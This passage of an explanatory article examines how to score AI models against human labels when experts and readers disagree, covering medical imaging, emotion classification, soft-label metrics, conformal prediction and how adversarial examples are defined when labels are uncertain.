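Elangovan and colleagues apply the same method to 201,079 mammograms from a population-wide screening study. Two doctors read each mammogram without AI help, and a third opinion settled their disagreements. The majority opinion became the ground truth.

No other doctor had read these mammograms, so the team created a "human" competitor by randomly picking one of the votes behind the ground truth. The human scores in the table measure how often that vote matches the majority of a group of votes that includes it.

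| Doctors' votes | Mammograms | AI's F1 | "Human" F1 | AI's accuracy | "Human" accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two disagreed | 15,834 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 42% | 66% |
| Unanimous | 185,245 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 58% | 100% |
| All | 201,079 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 56% | 97% |

When the doctors are unanimous, any vote matches the majority, so human accuracy must be 100%. When two doctors outvote a third, a randomly chosen vote matches the majority two times out of three, which is why human accuracy is 66%. These scores would be the same whether the doctors were excellent or guessing, so they do not show that doctors perform worse on difficult mammograms, although that may well be true.

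The AI's scores do compare it with an outside reference, but they are hard to interpret. Its precision and recall imply that the reanalysis counted it as positive on over 40% of the mammograms on which both doctors agreed. No screening programme could call back that many women. The system may have been set up to pick out clearly normal mammograms, in which case a positive answer would mean only "not clearly normal". The ground truth is also the doctors' suspicion of cancer rather than cancer itself. Mammography trials can count the cancers that screening finds or misses, which is a better basis for comparing an AI with doctors.

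### Does agreement cap accuracy?

A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, and cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems whose performance exceeded the agreement between their annotators. Many researchers instead treat inter-annotator agreement as a ceiling on accuracy, reasoning that if two people agree on 70% of texts, no model can agree with either of them on more than 70%.

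In the first simulation, two annotators have the same probability of labeling an item positive, which depends on one feature of the item. A model learns from 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and is then compared with both of them on 100 new items. Across 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while their F1 against each other was 0.58.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it is more consistent. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of calling a certain review positive, two annotators will agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always labels it positive will agree with either of them 70% of the time.

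Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds, made their answers more or less consistent, and in some versions withheld information from the model that the annotators had used. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. That proportion is weak evidence about real systems, because the team chose settings that would produce both outcomes. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven its answers were also partly random. Different thresholds helped the model, which learned a compromise and ended up closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

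Agreement still helps to predict a model's score. In the first simulation, runs with higher agreement between annotators tended to have higher model scores (a correlation of 0.48). So a benchmark with low agreement will usually have low scores, which may be why the idea of a ceiling seems plausible.

Elangovan and colleagues respond that a model can outscore humans on disputed cases by luck. With 100 cases and 60% agreement, a score anywhere between 50% and 70% is unsurprising. Luck could explain the result of a single small test, but it does not explain an advantage that persists on average over 100 simulations. They also say that the expected accuracy is about 60% for both humans and machines. That is true of a model that behaves like a randomly chosen expert, but a model that always predicts the most popular answer can do better.

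Suppose 60% of all experts favour a certain label for each case in a test. A five-person panel, drawn at random, will choose that label by majority 68% of the time. A model that always predicts it will therefore score 68%. A single expert matches the panel only 54% of the time, because the expert and the panel can each depart from the favoured label. The numbers depend on the size of the panel:

| Ground truth | Model that always predicts the favoured label | Single expert |
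|---|---|---|
| One expert | 60% | 52% |
| Majority of 5 experts | 68% | 54% |
| Majority of 25 experts | 85% | 57% |

Two experts agree on 52% of these cases, and the model scores higher than that in every row, so agreement between individuals is not a ceiling on accuracy. Accuracy is still limited because the model has no information about which experts will sit on the panel. Against a random panel of five, its best expected accuracy over many cases is 68%. It could exceed that by learning the habits of particular panel members, for example if the same people had labelled its training data.

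The table also shows that disputed cases can separate experts from guessers, but a test may need many of them. A coin-flipper would score 50%, and the best model clearly beats that on 100 disputed cases. The expert's lead over the coin-flipper is less than 4 percentage points, and it would take about 750 cases for that lead to reach two standard errors.

In medicine, this limit applies to a model's score but not to the accuracy of its diagnoses. A model could diagnose every patient correctly and still score 68% against a divided panel, and a biopsy or follow-up might show that the model was right. In sentiment analysis, if the aim is to predict how readers will respond, their unpredictability limits how well a model can predict.

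### Estimated ceilings for emotion prediction

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tries to measure that limit for GoEmotions, one of the emotion datasets described earlier. Inoshita scores a classifier against a randomly chosen annotator. If 60% of annotators would choose the most popular emotion for a text, even a perfect classifier will be wrong 40% of the time on that text. Averaging this error rate over all the texts gives the unavoidable error.

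The main classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time when the emotions were grouped into seven categories. Estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method, so the classifier could have considerable room for improvement or none.

The estimates differ so much because GoEmotions has an average of only 3.4 annotators per text. Suppose readers are split 60 to 40 between two emotions, so the unavoidable error is 40%. Three annotators will all choose the same label 28% of the time, making the text appear unambiguous. Otherwise they will split two to one, giving an estimated error of 33%. Calculating the error directly from the three labels therefore gives 24% on average, well below the true 40%. Other methods correct for this by using patterns from the rest of the dataset or assumptions about how labels are distributed, and their estimates depend on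 those assumptions.

Careless labels cause the opposite problem by making a clear text look ambiguous. Inoshita corrects for them by assuming that each annotator sometimes answers at random, which lowers the simplest estimate from 25.8% to 19.7%. Like the Dawid and Skene method, this correction can classify a consistent but unusual reader such as Cleo as careless, so it may remove some real differences in interpretation along with the careless errors.

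Using the same labels to estimate the limit and to score the classifier would also bias the result, so Inoshita divided each text's annotators into two groups, one for each purpose. With this split, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean the classifier made fewer errors than the theoretical minimum. Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimate or the comparison is faulty, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

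The only claim that held under every setting was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. This cautious lower bound applies to predicting one annotator's label. A classifier scored against the majority label of a larger group could have a lower minimum error, as the panel calculation shows.

The unavoidable share also depends on the classifier. With one of the intermediate methods, it was 73% for the weakest of five classifiers and 101% for the strongest, because a weaker classifier makes more mistakes that a better one could avoid. A larger model, ModernBERT-large, did no better than the best of the smaller ones, so these classifiers may have reached the limit. The comparison included only one general-purpose language model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, which was wrong 52.6% of the time after seeing eight examples. The results are therefore little evidence of what stronger language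 models could achieve.

Inoshita found a similar pattern for offensive language and irony. By the most cautious estimate, the unavoidable error was about 14% for each task. This accounted for 41% of one public classifier's errors on offensive language and 36% of another's on irony. Neither classifier had been adapted to the dataset, so unavoidable error would probably make up a larger share of a better classifier's errors. Before the correction for random answers, irony had looked more ambiguous than offensive language, which suggests that careless labelling caused part of the difference.

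More annotators should narrow these ranges. The lowest and highest estimates of unavoidable error were about 5 percentage points apart for BRIGHTER, which averages 8.5 ratings per text, and about 10 points apart for GoEmotions, even with only four categories. However, the two datasets also use different kinds of labels.

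## What should a model be scored against when experts disagree?

Evaluators can always score a model against the majority label. When experts disagree, evaluators can also split the results by level of agreement, use soft labels, compare the model with individual experts, or estimate statistically how likely each label is to be true. The choice can change which of two models scores higher. The majority label is good enough when experts nearly always agree, but when they often disagree, keeping every annotator's label and reporting more than one score is safer because each scoring method leaves out different information.

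| Scored against | What it measures | What it costs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | How often the model gives the most popular answer | Little, once the votes are in | The size of the majority and what the minority thought |
| Majority label, split by level of agreement | Whether the model fails on clear inputs or disputed ones | Several annotators per input and a larger test set | Mistakes that every annotator made |
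| Soft label | How well the model fits the spread of opinion | Several annotators per input, preferably many | Whether a minority vote was a slip or a real reading |
| Individual experts | Whether the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other | Separate labels from several experts on the same inputs | Whether the experts are right |
| Statistical model of the possible true labels | How much the score depends on which label is true | Assumptions about how annotators behave | The effect of those assumptions, unless evaluators vary them |

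### Two models and five reviews

Suppose five readers label five film reviews, and two models estimate the probability that each review is positive. A probability above 50% counts as "positive".

| Review | Readers who chose positive | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 5% |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% |

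Model A misclassifies one of the two unanimously labeled reviews by a narrow margin. Model B classifies both correctly but labels all three disputed reviews negative with high confidence.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the majority label | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | A |
| Matches on unanimous reviews | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | B |
| Matches on disputed reviews | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | A |
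| Average share of readers who chose the model's label | 56% | 68% | B |
| Average squared gap between the model's probability and the readers' share (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.15 | A |

The last two rows both use soft labels but give different models the better score. The share of readers depends only on the label a model outputs. A model loses 0.2 points for outputting the less popular label on a three-to-two review (0.4 instead of 0.6) but a full point for getting a unanimous review wrong, so Model A's one mistake lowers its score a lot. The squared gap uses the model's probabilities. Model A does well on it because its probabilities match the readers' split on the disputed reviews, and its mistake on the first review is penalised less because its confidence was low.

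The better score depends on how people will use the model. A company that files each review under one label should care how many readers would accept that label, while a company looking for reviews that divide its customers needs accurate probabilities. If obvious mistakes are the main worry, the reviews on which readers agree unanimously matter most. That is a good reason to split results by level of agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues did with *CheXpert*.

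### Sampling the possible diagnoses

Doctors often give several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and a majority label discards everything below the top. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a way to keep this information, and revised their study in 2025 as *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*. One of their examples is a lesion that six dermatologists assessed from photographs:

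| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising (tied) | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

The dataset's ground truth for this lesion is haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels that the dataset classes as medium-risk. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is on five of the six lists, and haemangioma is on four.

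The framework scores a model in five steps:

1. Convert each dermatologist's answer into a ranking. The dermatologists attached confidence values to their diagnoses, but these are not comparable between people, so only the order counts.
2. Estimate how plausible each condition is. The usual method gives a condition 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, and divides the points between tied conditions. Haemangioma gets 33% of the points here and melanoma 27%.
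3. Draw many alternative distributions that are compatible with the rankings. One might give haemangioma 35% and melanoma 25%, while another gives them 28% and 32%.
4. For each sampled distribution, check whether the model's guesses include the condition with the highest probability.
5. Average the results over the samples, then over all the cases in the test.

Standard evaluation stops after the second step and treats haemangioma as the truth. The third step accounts for the chance that six other dermatologists, or the same six on another day, would have ranked melanoma first.

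Stutz and colleagues compare two models that each make three guesses about this lesion. Model A's guesses are atypical naevus, haemangioma and ordinary mole, while Model B's are haemangioma, ordinary mole and melanoma. Both get full marks under standard evaluation because both include haemangioma. However, Model A's guesses include the top condition in 70% of the sampled distributions, and Model B's include it in all of them. The difference matters for the patient because only Model B's guesses include the cancer.

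Those percentages depend on how the samples are drawn. They come from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of draws without replacement. If λ_k is the plausibility of condition k, the probability that a dermatologist ranks k first and j second is

λ_k × λ_j / (1 − λ_k)

If the plausibilities are 40% for haemangioma and 30% for melanoma, for example, a dermatologist would rank haemangioma first and melanoma second 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6). The framework works backwards from the observed rankings to the plausibilities that could have produced them.

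A simpler method draws samples that vary around the point totals from the second step. Model A scores 52% with this method, and Model B scores 99%. Stutz and colleagues consider Plackett–Luce more suitable for these data, partly because the points system handles ties unintuitively. Model B scores higher with both methods, but the size of its lead differs.

### Results for the whole dataset

Stutz and colleagues applied the framework to four classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. To measure how certain the ground truth was for each case, they calculated annotation certainty, the share of samples that rank the most common top condition first. Annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases. They write in the abstract that uncertainty is significant for most cases, which is more than this result supports.

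The classifiers scored lower when the team allowed for this uncertainty. According to the abstract, standard evaluation can overestimate performance by several percentage points. Accuracy also varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable samples, so a smaller difference between two models could depend on which plausible labels were true.

"Overestimate" here means higher than the adjusted score. The study compares two ways of using the same dermatologists' opinions, so it does not show how often the classifiers identified the patients' actual conditions. The adjusted score will usually be lower for any model that tends to agree with the standard label, because another condition comes first in some samples. The classifiers were also trained on distributions from the points system that produced the standard labels, which may have helped them match those labels.

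The classifiers did much worse, and ranked differently, on a stricter test in which their two or three guesses had to match the two or three most plausible conditions exactly. A model can therefore be good at including the leading diagnosis but poor at choosing the alternatives. Stutz and colleagues warn that near-random second and third guesses could confuse or worry patients.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unsettled. This complicates the common safety check of measuring a model's accuracy on high-risk cases. The lesion above is high-risk if it is a melanoma and medium-risk if it is a haemangioma, so evaluators cannot be certain whether to include it.

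### How much to trust the annotators

The framework requires evaluators to assume how reliable the annotators are. The lower the assumed reliability, the more the sampled distributions can differ from the original estimate. In the simpler sampling method, reliability acts like the number of annotators whose labels produced the estimate. At infinite reliability, every sample is identical and the result is the same as standard evaluation.

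The five film reviews show how much this assumption can matter. The table gives the simpler method's results for Models A and B. Its second column shows how often the majority label remains the top label for a review that split the readers three to two.

| Assumed reliability | Majority label on top (3–2 reviews) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 61% | 66% |
| 15 | 79% | 67% | 64% |
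| Infinite | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Model B ranks above Model A if the votes are given the weight of five readers, but below it if they are given the weight of 15, even though the labels and predictions are the same in every row.

Stutz and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the labelling task could choose the reliability, or that evaluators could estimate it from data. If neither is practical, they recommend reporting results over a range of values. This is sensible, but the results won't always show which model is best. To those who object that their method adds assumptions to evaluation, they reply that majority voting makes assumptions too. Using a majority vote amounts to trusting the annotators completely, which few evaluators would defend.

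### Soft versions of common metrics

Evaluators can also adapt familiar metrics to soft labels without drawing samples. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* gives formulas for two of them, including the AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The soft version counts each case as partly positive and partly negative. If p_i is the share of experts who call case i positive, and the cases are in order from the model's highest score to its lowest, then

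soft AUC = sum of p_j × (1 − p_i) over all pairs with j ranked above i, divided by (sum of all p) × (sum of all 1 − p)

If three scans are called positive by 100%, 60% and 0% of experts respectively, their majority labels are positive, positive and negative. A model that ranks the third scan last gets a perfect ordinary AUC, regardless of how it orders the other two. Its soft AUC is 0.89 if it ranks the unanimously positive scan first and 0.71 if it ranks the disputed scan first. Soft AUC therefore rewards a model for being more confident that a scan is positive when more experts call it positive.

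Even the best possible ranking scores only 0.89, because the disputed scan counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative, and a model cannot rank a scan above itself. Soft scores therefore tend to be lower than ordinary ones, so a drop does not by itself show that a model is worse than people thought.

The researchers compared four image classifiers on nine tasks from one set of skin images and two of chest X-rays. The soft metrics changed the order of the classifiers on several tasks, including which came first. VGG-16 often ranked lower under ordinary metrics but was best on several tasks under the soft ones. For AUC, the R² between ordinary and soft scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Each R² is based on only four classifiers, so one unusual score can change it a lot. However, the rankings also changed when the team fully retrained the classifiers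 on *CheXpert* and when it tested models from the *CheXpert* leaderboard.

The strongest argument for the soft metrics is that their rankings were more consistent when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations. Still, a different ranking isn't necessarily better, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet assessed the full clinical impact of choosing models this way.

The soft AUC does not measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate either, because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases. A model that gives three scans probabilities of 99%, 98% and 97% has the same soft AUC as one that gives them 90%, 60% and 10%. The researchers suggest that VGG-16 may have done well because it was better calibrated, but better calibration would raise its score only if it also changed the ranking.

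### Comparing a model with individual experts

Evaluators can also skip the combined label and ask whether the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. *Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure based on this idea, which compares a model's predictions with those of annotators while accounting for how much the annotators disagree. For yes-or-no labels, evaluators can calculate it from summary statistics without the individual labels.

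A simple ratio of this kind divides the model's average disagreement with the annotators by the annotators' average disagreement with each other. In the film example, 6 of the 10 pairs of readers disagree on each three-to-two review and none disagree on the unanimous ones, so the readers' average disagreement is 36%. Model A disagrees with a reader 44% of the time and Model B 32%, which gives ratios of 1.22 and 0.89. A ratio below 1 means the model disagrees with readers less than they disagree with each other.

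Daks and colleagues tested their measure on two medical imaging tasks and report that their models exceeded the best human experts. The measure is based on agreement, so this result does not show that the models' diagnoses were more accurate. The simulations in the previous section showed that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other simply by being consistent. A model that shared the experts' mistakes would also score well.

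In a leave-one-out comparison, evaluators set one expert aside, use the other experts' labels as the reference, and score both that expert and the model against it. They repeat this for each expert. An expert's score therefore does not benefit from that person's own vote, unlike the "human" scores in the mammography reanalysis described earlier.

This approach requires separate labels from each expert, which public datasets often lack. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses SCIN, a collection of photographs that people took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had labelled each of 716 publicly available cases, and all three considered the images good enough to assess in 318 of them. The public dataset stores the diagnoses in a way that made it hard to tell which dermatologist had given each one, and only 78 cases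 remained in the comparison.

The 78 cases were harder than the 240 that the researchers had to exclude. They had more diagnoses per case, and the dermatologists were less confident and more evenly divided. Results from these cases may not apply to typical ones. Publishing each dermatologist's answers separately could have avoided this problem.

### STABLEVAL

A further option is to combine the labels according to how reliable each annotator seems to be. The Dawid and Skene method estimates the probability of each possible label, and evaluators often keep only the most probable one. STABLEVAL, which Bonagiri and colleagues designed for ranking AI systems, uses a similar model of annotators but keeps the probabilities and turns them into partial credit:

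credit for an answer = sum over quality levels of (probability of that level × points for that level)

Suppose a chatbot's answer has a 55% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 15% chance of being wrong, and these levels are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. STABLEVAL gives the answer its expected score, 0.70, while keeping only the most probable level would give it 1.

Bonagiri and colleagues want the ranking of systems to stay the same when some annotators drop out. Partial credit should help, since losing one annotator can reverse a narrow majority but usually changes a probability more gradually.

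They tested this on four collections of human judgements. The table shows how much the systems' ranks varied across subsets of annotators. Lower numbers mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
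| MSLR (summaries of medical research) | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was the most stable method only on MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on just 16.6% of answers. Even there, with all annotators included, it ranked the six chatbots in the same order as a majority vote did. It was the least stable method on the medical dataset, which has only 39 summaries and two annotators, too little information to estimate either annotator's reliability well. Medical test sets often have few annotators, so this limitation particularly affects them.

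In simulations where the true quality was known, Dawid and Skene's method had the lowest error in every setting. STABLEVAL did not always have a lower error than majority vote, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it consistently did. With three labels per item, for example, its mean squared error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority vote. STABLEVAL and Dawid and Skene's method also produced equally stable rankings in the simulations, to three decimal places. The evidence that keeping the probabilities makes rankings more stable therefore comes mainly from one dataset.

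Stability is useful only in a method that is also reasonably accurate. Ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable, but the ranking would be unrelated to their performance.

STABLEVAL bases partial credit on the probability that an answer is right, whereas a soft label gives the share of people who chose it. For the film reviews on which Cleo disagreed with Ann and Ben, the soft label would be 67% positive, but STABLEVAL would use a figure like the 95% from the earlier Dawid and Skene calculation. It therefore shares the Dawid and Skene method's weakness with consistent but unusual readers.

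### Confidence in disputed cases

A model that is well calibrated against majority labels can be overconfident about disputed cases. Suppose 60% of dermatologists would call each of 100 similar lesions a haemangioma and 40% would call it a melanoma. A very large panel would vote for haemangioma every time, so a model calibrated against the majority labels should give haemangioma a probability of 100%. If the patients' actual conditions happen to be split the same way as the dermatologists' opinions, 40 of the 100 patients have melanoma.

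Smaller panels reduce this overconfidence but do not remove it. By the panel calculation in the previous section, a model calibrated against the majority votes of five-person panels should give haemangioma a probability of 68%, still above the actual agreement of 60%. Adding annotators makes the majority label more stable but widens the gap between the model's confidence and the actual level of agreement.

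Scoring probabilities against soft labels avoids this problem, because the best possible prediction for these lesions is then 60%. Bonagiri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wright and Augenstein in which soft labels from crowdworkers led to better estimates of uncertainty than majority labels. But the 60% still describes opinion among dermatologists, so a model needs labels from biopsies or follow-up to give the correct probability of melanoma.

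### Prediction sets with a coverage rate

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a set of labels, such as "haemangioma or melanoma". Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the correct label at a stated rate. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set, which is a group of labelled cases that the model did not learn from.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct label in each case.
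3. Find a cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach.
4. For each new case, include every label whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the sets will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, but the rate can vary widely between types of case. For example, if 80% of cases are clear and 20% are ambiguous, sets that always contain the correct label for clear cases but only half the time for ambiguous ones still reach 90% overall.

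The guarantee also applies only to the kind of label in the calibration set. If those labels are majority votes, the prediction sets will contain the majority vote at the stated rate, but they may contain an individual expert's diagnosis less often. For the 100 lesions above, a prediction set containing only haemangioma would always include the large panel's vote but would include the diagnosis of only 60% of dermatologists.

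*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), also led by Stutz, measured this effect on skin conditions. The team calibrated prediction sets on voted labels to achieve 72% coverage, but coverage of the experts' own annotations fell short by 10% on average.

The team closed the gap by sampling several labels for each calibration case from the experts' combined opinions. For one of the lesions above, about 60% of the sampled labels would be haemangioma and 40% melanoma, so a set with only haemangioma would no longer reach 72% coverage, and most sets for such lesions would have to include both. Larger sets are less convenient for a doctor, but here they reflect real disagreement among the experts. The new guarantee still applies to the experts' opinions, and it would apply to the patient's disease only if the calibration labels came from a test such as a biopsy.

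### Matching readers' emotions

For emotion in text, the right target for a model may be the spread of readers' answers. If 60% of readers find a message angry and 40% find it sad, a model that reports this split describes the audience better than one that answers "angry". Researchers can get a distribution from a language model by asking it the same question many times or by having it estimate the percentages.

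Language models still often fail to reproduce how annotators disagree, according to several studies summarised by Bonagiri and colleagues, including one from 2026 by Ni and colleagues. The problem is worse for tasks that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. The study of TikTok posts described earlier found that the largest model is not always the best at reproducing this disagreement.

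When only a few readers label each text, part of a model's apparent error comes from the small sample. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of all readers would label a text "angry". With three readers, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and it differs from the correct prediction by an average of 23 percentage points. With 100 readers, the average difference shrinks to about 4 points. A fair test therefore needs many readers per text, or at least a comparison with how well one small group's labels predict another's.

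### Do soft labels preserve mistakes?

One objection to soft labels is that they make mistakes look like ambiguity. If one of five readers clicks the wrong button on a glowing review, the soft label becomes 80% positive. A model that gives the review an 80% chance of being positive then scores better than one that is certain, even though the certain model is right. This could happen often, because if each reader mislabels one review in 20 by accident, about 23% of clear reviews will have at least one wrong vote out of five. The majority label would rarely be wrong.

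Medical test sets also contain mistakes of this kind. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find suspicious images in six collections used to evaluate models, then asked several dermatologists to confirm the problems. The collections contained irrelevant images, near-duplicates and label errors, which soft labels do not correct.

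It is best to look for mistakes before calculating the soft labels, for example by asking annotators to review their own explanations, as *VariErr NLI* did. Automatically removing every unusual vote would be easier, but it would also delete legitimate minority opinions. When a biopsy settles a diagnosis, evaluators testing whether a model identifies the disease should use the biopsy result instead of the soft label, even if experts were evenly split on the photograph.

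The share of disagreement caused by mistakes will vary between datasets. Stutz and colleagues showed two dermatologists some of the cases with the lowest annotation certainty. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes or poor-quality annotation. The exercise was small and informal, but it suggests that a majority label would have hidden real uncertainty in most of those cases.

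The exercise could not detect mistakes that all the annotators made, because those cases would have had high certainty. None of the five ways of scoring can detect them either. In the simpler of the two sampling methods, a condition that no dermatologist listed has zero probability in every sample, so a model that correctly named it would get no credit.

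## What is an adversarial example if people disagree about the input?

Scoring an ordinary prediction requires one correct label, but testing a model with an adversarial example usually requires two, one for the original input and one for the changed version. People can disagree about either label.

### The usual definition

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give a typical definition. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed one, h the model's answer and g the correct label. Then x′ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

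1. x′ is close to x, which means that the distance between them is no more than a chosen limit.
2. The correct label is the same for both, so g(x) = g(x′).
3. The model is right about the original and wrong about the changed version, so h(x) = g(x) but h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

One example is a photograph of a panda with a little noise added. People still see a panda, but the model classifies it as a wombat.

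Only the first condition can be checked without an oracle, because anyone can measure how much the pixels have changed or count the words that differ. Checking the other two requires correct labels for both inputs. The test set usually supplies one for the original, but nobody has labelled the changed version because the attack has just created it.

Petersen and Zech interpret the ground truth g as the label a human would give the input. When more than one label is possible, g is the most probable one. If those probabilities are shares of readers, a review that 51% of readers call positive has the same ground truth as one that all of them call positive. Petersen and Zech rule out exact ties to avoid edge cases. If an altered image is unlike anything in the data that the probabilities describe, they assume that a person could still classify it.

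In most tests, researchers don't ask people about the altered inputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that labelling every altered image by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the original. They limit the size of the change so that the correct label should stay the same, and then only have to check whether the model's answer has changed.

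*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also adopts the small-change definition, but raises the question of which of two neighbouring inputs is adversarial. Suppose a model calls one review positive and a nearly identical one negative. If both have the same correct label, one answer must be wrong, but the change alone doesn't show which. If readers disagree about the reviews, it isn't certain that either answer is wrong.

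### Where the correct label comes from

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) define an oracle as the process that generates the ground truth for a task, and assume that it is free of noise. They write that the oracle for image classification is often a group of human annotators. In a footnote, they leave noisy oracles to future work.

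Their definition works better for another of their examples, a malicious PDF file that an attacker has disguised. Opening the file in a virtual machine and observing what it does settles whether it is still malicious. In medicine, a biopsy comes fairly close to such a test.

Wang and colleagues also measure the size of a change as the oracle perceives it. Someone reading a handwritten zero ignores the background, so changes there should count for little. The closeness condition therefore depends on the oracle too, and readers who disagree about sentiment may also disagree about whether a change is small. Cleo, who judged films by their endings, would probably give more weight to a new word in the last sentence than Ann would.

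Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", now prefers to define it more broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. The attacker can make large changes to an existing input or create a new one. A mistake here is a departure from an absolute standard of correct behaviour. Human labellers may be the best available approximation to that standard, but they make mistakes and see optical illusions.

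One of Goodfellow's examples is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. A vision model could only describe it as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit and guessed that it was an apple, but they weren't sure. Goodfellow knew the answer because he had taken the photograph, so there was a correct answer to judge both the model and his family against.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, start from the same definition, but the true class of an altered image is hard to define because the image is no longer a photograph of a real scene. They therefore count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unchanged image, and assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class.

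In medicine, the difficulty largely disappears if the label describes the patient. Changing the pixels of an X-ray does not change the patient's lungs, so the original diagnosis stays correct even if the alteration misleads every radiologist. If the label describes what the image shows, a large enough alteration changes the correct label. Similarly, if a film review's label describes the writer's opinion, it stays correct when someone else edits the text, but if it describes what the text conveys, an edit can change the correct label.

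Goodfellow's standard and Elsayed's rule both allow for adversarial examples that fool people. A person can be wrong about the facts, or can give an altered image a different label from the one people gave the original. But if the correct label for an altered image is whatever people call it, people can't be wrong about it. If an altered picture of a cat makes everyone answer "dog", then "dog" is the correct label by that definition, and a model that answers "cat" is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether a number is prime, where the answer doesn't depend on what people guess.

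Their objection is strongest when the same people, under the same conditions, both define the correct label and take the test. A hurried person can still be wrong if careful human judgement defines the label, as can an individual if a majority defines it. In their own experiment, people saw images for a fraction of a second, and the changes were small enough that someone with unlimited time would still recognise the original class.

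### One changed word

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Gain* that a small change can justify a different answer when a sentence is on the border between two sentiments. One of their examples is a review that calls a film as lively and fun as it is "unapologetically dumb". When an attack replaced "dumb" with "ineffective", a classifier's probability that the review was positive fell from 99% to 1%. The paper reports no human labels for the new sentence, and readers could reasonably disagree about its sentiment.

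Suppose nine out of ten readers call a review positive. After an attacker changes one word, six of the ten still call it positive, but a classifier's probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.10. Whether the changed review is an adversarial example depends on how evaluators decide its correct label.

If evaluators keep the original label, an altered input can count as an adversarial example even when people disagree about it. For example, a positive review counts if a small change makes the model answer "negative". But it would still count if no reader found the altered review positive, so this rule can penalise a model for recognising a change of meaning. This is a real risk, since *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) found that people's accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on the altered texts.

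The changed review also counts as an adversarial example if evaluators use the majority label, because most readers chose "positive" both times. As in ordinary scoring, this rule ignores how large the majority is, and other readers might have voted the other way. If 60% of all readers find the changed review positive, a random group of ten will have a negative majority 17% of the time, and the model's answer would then count as correct.

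A near-unanimity rule might require nine out of ten readers to agree on each version, which would exclude the changed review because only six agree. This avoids counting an error against the model when readers are unsure, but it also ignores how much more the model's output shifted than the readers' judgments. The new word changed the minds of three readers in ten and took the model from 95% confidence in "positive" to 90% confidence in "negative". The rule also limits the test to texts that stay clear after the change, although real attackers can use any text.

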